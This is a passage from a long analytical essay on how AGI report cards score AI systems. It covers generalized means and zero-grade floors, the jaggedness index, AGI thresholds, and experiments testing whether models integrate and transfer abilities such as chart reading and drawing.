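Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way of averaging instead of the weights. The method uses a family of formulas known as generalized means. Raise each of the *n* grades to a power *p*, average the results, then undo the power:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent *p* sets the compensability, which is how much high grades can make up for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low grades pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* grades. At *p* = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the grades' reciprocals. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest grade.

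If a system gets 100 in nine rows and 10 in the tenth, its ordinary average is 91, its geometric mean is 79, its harmonic mean is 53 and its minimum is 10. All four correctly summarize the same card and differ only in how much the weak row lowers the result.

A grade of exactly zero causes trouble, because any product that includes zero is zero and 1/0 has no value. Fourati therefore replaces a zero with a tiny positive number, a floor. For GPT-5, the nine other grades multiply to 90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30 ≈ 7.26 × 10¹⁵. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product times the floor:

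| Floor in place of the zero | Calculation | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | (7.26 × 10¹⁵ × 1)^(1/10) | about 39 |
| 0.0001% | (7.26 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁴)^(1/10) | about 15 |
| 0.000001% | (7.26 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶)^(1/10) | about 10 |

GPT-5 is the same in all three lines, and only the floor changes. Each time the floor becomes a hundred times smaller, the score falls by another 37%, so it approaches zero as the floor shrinks.

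The paper is unclear about the size of the floor. Fourati sets it at 10⁻⁶, but grades run from 0 to 100 in the main text and from 0 to 1 in the appendix, so the floor could be 0.000001% or 0.0001%. The published geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, which Fourati calculated from an earlier version of the grades that totaled 58, fits a floor of 0.0001%.

Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence. By that standard, both values are far too small. A zero for memory storage means that GPT-5 missed every threshold in the row, but it may still remember a little. No test with a few hundred questions could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%. A floor of 1% would be easier to defend, but it would more than double GPT-5's combined score.

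### The area under the curve

Fourati avoids picking one value of *p* by plotting M(p) for every *p* from −1 to 1 and taking the average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by its width of 2. The result is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, again from the version that totaled 58. The same calculation on the current grades gives 23%. The table below uses a floor of 0.0001% and adds three imaginary systems. Fourati also simulated one of them, which has memory storage raised to 30.

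| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest row | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0.2 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5, reasoning raised from 70 to 100 | 60 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-5, memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 | 54 |
| 100 in nine rows, 0 for memory storage | 90 | 25 | 0 | 38 |

When the floor is tiny, changing it affects the area score less than the geometric mean. Lowering the floor from 0.0001% to 0.000001% reduces GPT-5's area score by less than one point, because M(p) is already close to zero for most negative values of *p*. But a floor of 1% raises the score from 23 to about 36, so a change in ability too small for any of the tests to detect would have the same effect.

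The last line of the table shows the system with amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It gets 38, the same as a system that scores 38 in every row. The two might be about equally useless for a two-week project, but the system with amnesia would be far better at translating a contract in one sitting. How much a strong ability can make up for a weak one depends on the task, so no single value of *p* can be right for all tasks, and averaging over a range of values doesn't change that.

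Fourati argues for a strict formula largely from research on people, using the correlations behind CHC theory and evidence that limits on working memory can hold back reasoning. This is good evidence that human abilities are connected, but it doesn't show how much a weak row limits the other rows in a machine, which is what the exponent is supposed to represent.

Fourati also supports the area score with outside evidence, showing that it matches results on hard reasoning tests better than the average does. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the solver must work out, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 High about 10%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's area score of 24 than to its average of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on another test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its area score of 7.

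This evidence is thin because it covers only two models, each with a different test, and Fourati's second example doesn't fit the pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets an area score of 67% across 17 public benchmarks but only 31% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. Later models have also come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2. If the two scores really matched, those models would need area scores close to 100%, but a system with a zero in any row can't get more than about 38% on a ten-row card. There was little reason to expect the scores to match, since a system can solve these puzzles without remembering anything from one day to the next. In 2025, GPT-5 was weak at the puzzles and also had no lasting memory, and the resemblance between its two scores was probably a coincidence.

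Another weakness of strict formulas is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the rows too, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, mainly because it got zero for adaptation, one of five subtests. Its hearing score falls from 60 to nearly zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But anyone who divides abilities finely enough will find something that a given system or person can't do at all. Most adults would score close to zero under a strict formula that covered a few hundred narrow abilities.

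### The jaggedness index

A different approach is to measure how uneven a profile is, separately from how high it is. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index for this. It puts every test on a human scale by subtracting the average human score from the system's score and dividing by the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely they spread. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations the system is above or below the average person. Each z-score is capped, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extremely high score can't dominate the index. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores across all the tests.

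The worked example compares two Google models on two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest marked out of 15, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model's 41% gives a z-score of −1.02. With only two tests, the index *J* is half the distance between the z-scores, or about 1.50 for this model. Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its *J* is 0.91. The newer model is smoother, mostly because it improved on the puzzles.

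Morris and colleagues make clear that the numbers illustrate a method and don't measure either model's overall unevenness. The numbers also depend on a mixed human baseline. The human mathematics scores come from contestants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the human puzzle scores come from a more ordinary sample. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

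A low index also doesn't mean that a system has general ability. If a system scores two standard deviations below the human average on every test, all its z-scores are −2 and *J* is 0, the smoothest possible score, even though about 98% of people would beat it on each test. A model can become smoother by getting worse. If Gemini 3 Pro had made no progress on the puzzles and its mathematics z-score had dropped to 0.80, its index would still have been 0.91. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a system that is equally bad at everything scores 0, and they recommend using the index only alongside other measures. It is useful when the reader also knows the lowest z-score and the average, which rose from 0.49 to 1.38 in their example.

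The choice of rows also matters, because the same model's grades could look even on one card and jagged on another. Morris and colleagues describe cards based on cognitive abilities, practical skills, or the tasks people actually use AI for. A cognitive card has ten to twenty rows, while one European list of job skills has about 14,000 entries.

### Thresholds for calling a system AGI

Public claims about AGI often come without a threshold. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

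The two report cards provide three more definite standards. The first is scoring above the human median in all ten DeepMind faculties, and Burnell and colleagues expect a system that does so to perform well in many real-world settings. The second is reaching the 99th percentile in all ten, and the third is scoring 100% on the Hendrycks card.

All of these requirements set a minimum for the lowest grade. A system passes the median test only if its lowest grade is above the median, and it can average 100 only if every grade is 100. The choice of formula makes no difference at that point, since every generalized mean of ten perfect grades is 100. The dispute over averages is therefore about what partial scores mean. Calling a system "57% of the way to AGI" is probably meaningless, because the percentage changes with the formula and nobody has shown that the next ten points are as hard to gain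 as the last ten, or would make as much difference.

The median test looks the most sensible of the three, because it uses people as the standard and doesn't require a system to be exceptional in any row. But it is sensitive to error. Suppose a system is somewhat above the median in every row, and each row's test has a 90% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the system has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten. A single pass or fail means little unless the card gives error margins for each row.

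The 99th percentile is harder to measure. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are above it, so a few unusual volunteers could shift the threshold. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to calculate. They also say that even a system at the 99th percentile in every area would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

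A system can have large effects even if it passes none of these tests and gets a low verdict on generality. Morris and colleagues treat each level of AGI as a minimum that a system may exceed on some tasks, and they think a system that excels at the right tasks could transform parts of the economy long before its minimum ability reaches the human level.

### Whether one gap disqualifies a system

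Under every threshold so far, a system fails if it lacks a single ability. Some researchers think this is unfair, because people have gaps too. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature, argues that current language models already have general intelligence. Its standard is "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with sufficiency judged by familiar examples of intelligent beings. Salvaggio (2026) quotes this standard in order to criticize it in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

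A child, an average adult and Einstein all have general intelligence despite their different strengths and weaknesses, and Chen and colleagues want the same allowance for machines (summarized in detail in ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*). General intelligence doesn't require perfection, nor does it require every possible ability. Nobody expects every physicist to equal Einstein, and people are intelligent even though they can't move eight arms independently like an octopus or see some of the light that many insects see.

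Erika Johnson of UC San Diego outlines the three tiers of positive evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that insisting on the third would be unreasonable because hardly any human reaches it.

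None of the tiers in this outline tests whether a system remembers anything from one day to the next, so a model with GPT-5's profile could pass the first two with a zero for memory storage. Chen and colleagues would presumably reply that this is one more uneven profile, but human profiles aren't usually uneven in this way. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so if someone was outstanding at mathematics but couldn't retain a story for two days, doctors would look for an injury or a disease.

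Still, Chen and colleagues are right that one zero can't always decide the verdict. A blind lawyer has general intelligence, but on the Hendrycks card she would get zero for vision and lose marks for working memory. A rule based on the lowest row would give her zero overall. Burnell and colleagues allow for such cases, at least with machines, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Losing the ability to form lasting memories is different, because a person with severe amnesia usually can't learn a new job or live alone, even though they can reason and hold a good conversation.

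These cases differ in how much else depends on the missing ability. Reynolds calls this impact centrality, meaning how far performance in other areas falls when one ability gets worse. Researchers could measure it in a machine by weakening one component and retesting the rest. If a model without lasting memory also failed at planning, at learning from mistakes and at any job longer than a day, that would be a good reason not to call it "general". If nearly everything else still worked, the gap would be more like blindness. Reynolds grants that such experiments are difficult with commercial models, because outsiders can't access their internal workings.

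The published replies to Chen and colleagues mostly dispute a different part of the argument. Salvaggio objects that engineers built language models to produce convincing language, so treating it as evidence of intelligence is circular. This is a fair warning about conversation, but it is a weaker objection when a system correctly solves a new mathematics problem. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is Marcus's longer version of a reply in Nature that he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They argue that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high benchmark scores, which companies can often game, don't demonstrate it. If they are right, filling in the missing row wouldn't be enough, because the good grades would also be in doubt.

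*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) casts doubt on the phrase "human-level". People differ by education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. Even a typical person fails at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do easily, so humans don't meet any formal standard of generality either. That undermines Chen and colleagues as much as their critics, because a claim that AI has reached the human level assumes that such a level exists. In practice, a report card can avoid the problem by naming the sample of people and the tests, then reporting which rows fall short.

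### When a better card is real progress

Someone comparing the cards of two models first has to rule out chance. Suppose one model gets 70% right on the benchmark of 200 questions about bus timetables, and its successor gets 76%. With that many questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the difference between them has a margin of about nine, so the improvement could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question or using more questions would narrow the margin.

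Comparing two models on ten rows instead of one makes a false alarm more likely. If the models are identical and each row's test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, there is about a 40% chance that at least one row will show one. Averaging the ten rows reduces this problem because independent errors partly cancel. The lowest score doesn't benefit from averaging, so it is one of the least certain numbers on the report card, even though it matters most for a threshold.

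Cutoffs can also make a small change look large. The cutoff for deduction on the Hendrycks card is 86%, so a rise from 85% to 87% could add two points to the total, as much as a model gets for mastering calculus. A comparison of two cards should therefore include the raw scores as well as the points.

A real difference should also last. Reynolds gives the example of a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session. To check a whole profile, Reynolds would retest the model after delays, on different kinds of problem, or without its usual supports, and calculate the correlation *r* between the old grades and the new ones. The stability score is (1 + *r*) / 2, averaged over the retests. A score of 1 means that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unchanged, and 0.5 means that the two patterns are unrelated. The score measures only the pattern,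 so it would still be 1 if every one of GPT-5's grades fell by half. The retests therefore also need to show that the grades themselves have not fallen.

Once a change is large enough and lasts, its importance depends on which ability improved. In the earlier table, raising GPT-5's reasoning from 70 to 100 would add three points to the average, as would raising its memory storage from 0 to 30. Better reasoning would make the model more useful at things it can already do, while better memory might let it do things it can't do at all, such as learning a colleague's preferences over a month. The memory improvement therefore counts more toward a claim of generality, provided that the model uses the new memory in its other work.

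Counting and naming the rows below an agreed level gives a better picture of progress than the minimum or the average. GPT-4 scored zero in four rows (reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing), while GPT-5 scores zero in only one. The lowest score is zero for both, so looking only at the minimum would be too strict and would show no progress in two years.

Gains in rows that were already strong are the weakest evidence of generality, and a card may not record them at all. GPT-5 already scores 100 in mathematics, so if its successor proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, its grade in that row would still be 100. The achievement might be more important than anything else on the card, but it would count toward generality only if it led to improvement in the other nine rows.

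## Testing whether abilities work together

Ten good grades could come from ten separate programs that never exchange information. The report card would look excellent even if the program that reads charts could not pass its numbers to the one that adds them.

Integration is the use of several abilities on one task, with each supplying what the others need. Researchers can measure it with a composite task, which requires two or more abilities. They compare the system's success on that task with the success predicted from its results on the separate parts.

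Having abilities that work together is different from breadth, which is the number of abilities a system has, and from balance, which is how even its grades are. The ten separate programs have plenty of both, but their abilities don't work together. A warehouse robot that can only see, plan and grasp has neither, but it uses its abilities together if it tightens its grip when it sees a box slipping. Abilities can also work together in a system made of modules. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain has modules with different functions, and that these are interconnected.

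### Chart reading plus arithmetic

Suppose a system reads values off charts correctly 90% of the time, and does the arithmetic correctly 80% of the time when given the right values. A tester then asks it for total sales from charts, which requires both. If the errors are independent, so that a misreading is no more likely when the arithmetic is hard, the system should get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the totals right. Out of 1,000 charts, it would get both parts right on 720, only the reading on 180, only the arithmetic on 80, and neither on 20.

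Errors may not be independent, but that can change the prediction only slightly. Of the 1,000 charts, the system misreads 100 and fails the arithmetic on 200. It can do both parts on 700 charts if those failures never occur on the same chart, and on 800 if it also fails the arithmetic on every chart it misreads. A composite score anywhere from 70% to 80% is therefore possible even if combining the two abilities causes no loss or gain.

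A score of 50% is well below that range. On at least 200 charts, the system could do each part separately and still got the total wrong. A score of 85% is above the range, so on at least 50 charts it got the total right despite failing one of the parts. The system may be using one ability to check the other. For instance, the slices of a pie chart should add up to 100%, so if they come to 130%, the system can tell that it has misread one and look again. It may also have found a way to get the answer without reading the chart.

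The total score still leaves a lot open, because it doesn't show which charts the system got right. If the errors on the parts are independent, these are the possibilities:

| Composite score | What it suggests | Possible success rate on the 720 charts where the system passed both parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the system loses something when it combines the parts | 31% to 69% |
| 72% | it combines them about as well as independent errors predict | 61% to 100% |
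| 85% | the parts help each other, or there is a shortcut | 79% to 100% |

A system that scores 72% might have succeeded on exactly the 720 charts where it could do both parts. It would get the same score if it failed on 280 of those and succeeded on the 280 charts where it couldn't do both, though that would be very strange.

A better test uses each chart three times: once for reading, once for arithmetic with the correct values supplied, and once for the whole problem. The tester then counts how often the system solved the whole problem on charts where it passed both parts. A low rate means the system has the abilities but fails to combine them. Its success rate on the remaining charts is worth reporting separately, because any help one ability gives the other would appear there.

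Even a well-integrated system wouldn't reach 100% on this measure, because language models often answer the same question differently on another attempt. If the system repeats both parts and passes both again on 95% of the charts, its composite rate should be judged against 95%. It can also be compared with the rate for people. If adults who can do both parts get the total right 93% of the time, a system with the same rate combines these abilities as well as they do.

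### What can distort a composite score

The composite task may contain more work than the separate tests. If the total requires reading four bars, and the system reads each one correctly 90% of the time, it will read all four correctly only 66% of the time. Multiplying by the 80% for arithmetic gives about 52%. The extra readings alone account for the drop, which could be mistaken for a failure of integration. The separate reading test therefore has to ask for the same four bars.

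Correlated errors have the opposite effect. A badly printed chart with long decimals is hard to read and also makes the arithmetic hard, so both parts tend to fail together. The composite score could then reach 80% without the abilities helping each other. Matching the parts to the composite item by item also deals with this.

It can be hard to detect when a system has used a shortcut instead of reading a chart's bars and adding them. The caption might state the total, or the chart and its answer might have been in the training data. To check, the tester can change the height of one bar and see whether the answer changes by the right amount. A composite task may also need a third ability that neither separate test measures. To find which quarter grew fastest, for example, the system has to decide which bars to read, whereas the separate reading test specifies them. A failure on the composite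 task might then be due to poor planning, so the tester would need to test planning separately.

### The weakest-link experiments

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 language models from 2024 combine abilities. The test has 100 prompts for each of seven abilities (English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long documents and Spanish) and 100 for each of seven pairs. For example, working out whether rainfall in Tokyo has been rising or falling over ten years requires searching the web and reasoning about the results. GPT-4o graded every answer on a five-point scale, using as a guide three answers that human experts had already rated. The researchers then converted the averages to a scale of 1 to 100.

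Zhong and colleagues then looked at the 58 cases where a model's scores on the two separate abilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of them, the score for the pair was lower than the score for either ability alone. In the other 20, it fell between the two but closer to the lower one. The average score was 65.72 for single abilities and 58.67 for pairs. They conclude that the weaker ability limits performance on the combined task.

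This is decent evidence that a strong ability does little to make up for a weak one in these pairs, which counts against taking a plain average of the grades. It is much weaker evidence that the models fail to integrate their abilities, because ordinary errors in each ability can put a pair's score below both individual scores. In the chart example, 72% is lower than both 90% and 80% even though nothing goes wrong in combining the abilities. Multiplying the individual scores wouldn't give the expected score for these pairs, because the scores are ratings of quality, not success rates.

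The prompts for the pairs were also mostly different from the prompts for the single abilities. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, with 10% easy prompts, 30% medium and 60% hard, but the differences between pairs suggest they didn't fully succeed. For long documents combined with coding, all 11 qualifying scores were below the scores for both single abilities. For tool use combined with coding or reasoning, all six were above the score for the weaker ability. Some pairs may be harder to combine than others, or the long-document coding prompts may just have been hard.

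Two of the pairs allow a fairer comparison, because their prompts were Spanish translations of the English ones. Averaged over the 17 models, the reasoning score fell by about 1.6 points when the same problems appeared in Spanish, and five models scored slightly higher. For image recognition, the average drop was about 0.6 points. Both drops are far smaller than the seven-point gap between single abilities and pairs overall. Either Spanish is unusually easy to combine with other abilities, or much of the gap comes from harder prompts.

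Zhong and colleagues also tried changing one ability at a time by adding instructions to the model's prompt. Claude 3 Haiku was better at reasoning than at recognizing images. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.85 points but lowered its image score by 0.99, and the combined score fell by 3.46. Instructions for images raised its image score by 3.71 and lowered its reasoning score by 1.36, and the combined score rose by 4.58. In ten of the 18 combined scores they examined this way, one ability improved while the other declined, and in nine of those ten the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability.

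An intervention like this is better evidence than a comparison between models, but the instructions weren't very selective. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, instructions meant to improve Spanish lowered the Spanish score by a point and raised the image score by five. The image instructions raised the image score by more than six points, but the score for images and reasoning together didn't improve, perhaps because reasoning had dropped by more than three points and was now the weaker of the two. A developer who wants better results on combined tasks should probably still start with the weakest ability. This experiment can't show whether the abilities also fail to work together, because it never tested them separately and together on the same items.

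### General-Level and the comparison with specialists

In *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose General-Level, a ranking in which a model can rank high only if its abilities show synergy. They applied it to more than 100 multimodal models, which handle pictures, sound or video as well as text, using over 700 tasks and about 325,800 test items. The two main kinds of task are comprehension, such as answering a question about a picture, and generation, such as producing a picture.

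Fei (2025), in slides also titled *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, sets out five levels:

| Level | What the level means | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a specialist that does one task | its score on that task |
| 2 | many tasks, no synergy | average over comprehension and generation |
| 3 | synergy between tasks | counts only scores that beat the best specialist |
| 4 | synergy between comprehension and generation | harmonic mean of the scores for the two |
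| 5 | synergy that also improves language | counts language scores that beat the best language specialists |

No model reached level 5. Few models beat the best specialists, and only a few showed synergy between comprehension and generation. Mini-Gemini showed the most synergy, mainly with images. Language appeared to help the models with pictures and sound, but learning from pictures or sound did not clearly improve their language.

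These results depend on what counts as synergy. The project's Hugging Face page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, strictly defines synergy to mean that a model should do better when it handles tasks A and B jointly than when it handles either alone. Checking that would mean training comparable models on A, on B and on both. The ranking uses a simpler rule, which is that a general model shows synergy at a task if it beats the best specialist.

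The simpler rule can give a model too much or too little credit. A general model trained on a thousand times more data might beat a small specialist at captioning photographs even if none of its other tasks helped. Another model might gain much from its other tasks and still lose to a specialist tuned for that one task, which is why Fei himself calls the comparison unfair. A model could also lose its level without changing if someone released a better specialist.

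Level 4 has a different problem. Its harmonic mean rewards a model for being about equally good at comprehension and generation, but a model could score highly without ever having to interpret a picture and produce one in the same task. Even the strict definition mostly concerns what a model gains from training on two tasks, not whether it uses two abilities together to solve a problem. General-Level is a sensible attempt to reward more than a long list of skills, but it doesn't measure integration the way the chart test does.

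### Drawing as an aid to seeing

A person stuck on a geometry problem often adds a line to the diagram and looks at it again. Some recent AI models, called unified multimodal models, can both interpret and generate images, so researchers can test whether these models benefit from doing the same.

In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models, most of them unified, on 3,000 visual problems, including geometry, mazes, charts and optical illusions. They compared each unified model with the image-reading model it was built from, which can't draw. This mostly shows the effect of training on both abilities. They also compared each unified model's direct answers with its answers after drawing a picture to help itself. This second comparison tests integration, because the model is the same and only its use of drawing changes.

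Drawing first usually made the answers worse, and the unified models generally scored below their predecessors. The exceptions were spatial problems, visual illusions and multi-round puzzles, where drawing or the training behind it helped. The general result is more striking because Wen and colleagues chose problems on which a drawing should be useful. How engineers join the two abilities may also matter. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that joint training improved understanding and harmed generation in one network design, and did the reverse in another.

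When drawing doesn't help, the model may be drawing badly or failing to use a good drawing. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, RealUnify, that distinguishes these cases by giving the model the same kind of problem both directly and step by step. If a model can do the steps but fails the whole problem, it has trouble combining them.

Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, separate the two explanations by replacing the model's drawing with a perfect one. They used six kinds of puzzle, among them mazes, sliding blocks and a tile-matching game, and required a complete solution that a program could check, so guessing was of little use. In one condition the model reasoned in words alone. In another it first drew a grid with coordinates over the puzzle. In a third, the researchers supplied a correct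 grid. Some of the results on easy puzzles, in percent, show how different the reasons for failure can be:

| Model and puzzle | Words alone | Own drawing | Perfect drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2, tracing a path | 25 | 50 | 90 |
| Nano-Banana, matching tiles | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| LongCat-Next, maze | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| MammothModa2, maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nano Banana 2, an image model from Google, gained 25 points from its own drawing, which is a sign of two abilities working together. It would have gained another 40 from a better drawing. Its predecessor, Nano-Banana, could use a good grid to match tiles but couldn't draw one. MammothModa2 failed even with a perfect grid, so better drawing wouldn't have helped it. Each kind of puzzle had only 20 easy examples, so a five-point difference is a single puzzle, but most of the differences here are much larger.

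Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak visual understanding is usually the bigger obstacle. Across eight open models and six kinds of puzzle, models did worse with their own drawings than with perfect ones in only 12 of 48 comparisons. But many of those models scored zero or near zero in every condition, so replacing their drawings couldn't reveal much about the effect of drawing quality. For the two Google models, drawing quality often mattered a lot. The gains from perfect drawings also shrank as the puzzles got harder. With a perfect grid, LongCat-Next solved 60% of the easy mazes, 13% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

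In another experiment, the researchers tested Qwen3.6-Plus, a model that can read images, on easy mazes and gave it several kinds of pictures from another source. It scored 70% with words alone, 60% with random noise, 83% with drawings by Nano Banana 2, and 15% with a picture of a different maze. The model evidently used the pictures, since a misleading one lowered its score far more than a meaningless one. But it didn't reliably notice that the misleading picture contradicted the problem. A good test of integration should therefore include some wrong information from one of the parts, to see whether the system catches it.

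The same study also traced an apparent synergy to a hint in the test procedure. Earlier tests had reported large gains when models solved such puzzles one move at a time and drew the new position after each move. On the parking puzzles, a model called Show-o2 went from 0% to 56.6%. But the test procedure gave the model the number of moves in the best solution and held it to that number. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because scores stayed high even when they replaced the drawings with noise. When they removed the hint and made the models judge for themselves when they had finished, Show-o2 fell back to 0% and another model, LLaDA2.0-Uni, fell from 40% to 0%.

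All of this concerns puzzles on a flat board and only one pair of abilities. Research on other pairs is uneven. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which classifies papers about language models by the abilities they study, finds language and reasoning together in 11.7% of papers, perception and language in 4.5%, and memory and language in 1.4%. A paper can study two abilities without testing them in combination, so composite tests involving memory may be rarer still. Long jobs depend heavily on memory, which makes this a serious gap.

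### Composite faculties and mixed rows

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to testing whether abilities work together than a plain list of abilities does. Burnell and colleagues included two composite faculties to show how well a system uses several faculties together. The first, problem solving, is finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain. The second, social cognition, is interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

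A grade for a composite faculty still doesn't separately measure how well abilities work together. To calm an angry customer, for example, a system needs to notice the customer's tone, remember what a colleague promised last week, work out what the customer believes, and hold back a reply that is accurate but insulting. If the system does badly, it might have a poor memory, or it might have all these abilities but fail to use them at the right moment. If it does well, it may have practiced on thousands of similar complaints. The grade shows how many people the system outperforms, but not whether it does better or worse than its separate abilities would predict.

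The framework does have most of the materials for a proper test, because it also requires tasks that isolate each faculty. Designers would need to build those tasks from the same cases as the composite ones. In the customer example, they would ask the system separately what the tone was, what the colleague had promised and what the customer believed, then have it handle the whole conversation. If it answers each question correctly but still offers a refund that the company has already paid, it has failed to use information it could identify when asked directly.

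Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that abilities depend on one another, and they compare a mind to an engine to make this point. But their report card tests narrow abilities separately, because they worry that a system can pass a general task with a compensatory strategy, using something it is good at to cover for something it lacks. Testing this way is good for finding a missing ability, but it removes most of the situations in which abilities have to work together.

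Some of their tests mix abilities anyway. To recall the gist of a movie two days later, a system has to follow the pictures and speech, understand the story and store it. A pass would be good evidence that these abilities had worked together, but a failure would be hard to interpret. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so it would presumably fail however well it combined sight and sound.

### Evidence from inside the model

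Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can disable one component, such as a group of artificial neurons, and repeat the tests. Reynolds proposed something similar for finding out which abilities the others depend on. It can also show how two abilities connect, provided that the researchers test both parts and the composite task each time. For the system that reads charts, the results might look like this:

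| Component disabled | Reading | Arithmetic | Composite | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 80% | 72% | |
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | A is needed for reading, and the composite falls as expected (0.5 × 0.8) |
| B | 90% | 80% | 35% | B carries the numbers from one part to the other, or does something only the composite needs |
| C | 20% | 15% | 3% | nearly everything depends on C |

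Only component B provides evidence about integration. Removing C could disable every ability even if the abilities don't work together, just as cutting the power to a factory stops machines that run independently. Researchers also need to disable random components of the same size to measure how much damage any such loss would cause. If disabling a component changes nothing, it may be irrelevant, or another component may have taken over its work.

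Another approach is to look for a shared format inside the model. A model might represent the number 40 in much the same way whether it read it from a bar or from a sentence. A shared format would let the model's arithmetic use numbers from either source, but it wouldn't prove that the arithmetic does so. To test this, researchers could change the internal representation of one bar's value from 40 to 60 while the model is working out the total. If the answer rises by 20, the arithmetic is using the value read from the chart, at least for that chart.

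Such components need to be labeled as carefully as the abilities on a report card. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, associates mathematical computation with three benchmarks, all made up of arithmetic word problems. A model has to read these problems as well as calculate, so a component that matters for them could support reading, arithmetic or the connection between the two. Researchers would need separate tests of pure calculation and pure reading to tell which.

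Many people who design these cards would say that only behavior should count, and Burnell and colleagues expect that machines may lack some human processes and have others that people don't. Looking only at behavior seems right for deciding whether a system has integrated abilities. If ten separate programs could pass new composite tasks as often as people do, including tasks with misleading information, it would be odd to mark them down for being separate. A model that gets the total wrong should also fail the task, even if it uses a common format internally.

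Internal evidence is more useful for predicting how a model will perform on combinations of abilities that nobody has tested. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so any set of composite tasks will leave most of them out. If the same component passes information between the abilities in every pair researchers have examined, there is some reason to expect it to work in the next pair. But if the model has learned a separate route for each pair, good results on 44 pairs are a poor predictor of the result on the 45th.

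## Whether gains in one ability reach the others

Two abilities can work together on a task even if improving one does nothing for the other. Better arithmetic would help a chart-reading system get more totals right, but the system would still misread as many bars as before. This matters for AGI because a system that improves only at what it practices needs separate training for every task.

A report card needs evidence of transfer, which happens when training a system on one ability improves another ability in the same system. Models that score high on one test tend to score high on others, and people often cite this as evidence that gains spread. But this correlation across many systems can be strong even when there is no transfer.

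### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor at the top of CHC theory, called *g*, to explain why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The correlations determine how large this factor is. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 and one factor accounts for all of that correlation. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with the factor, so each test must correlate with the factor at √0.5, or about 0.71. The square of that, 0.5, is the share of the differences in test scores that the factor accounts for. In real samples of people, the factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

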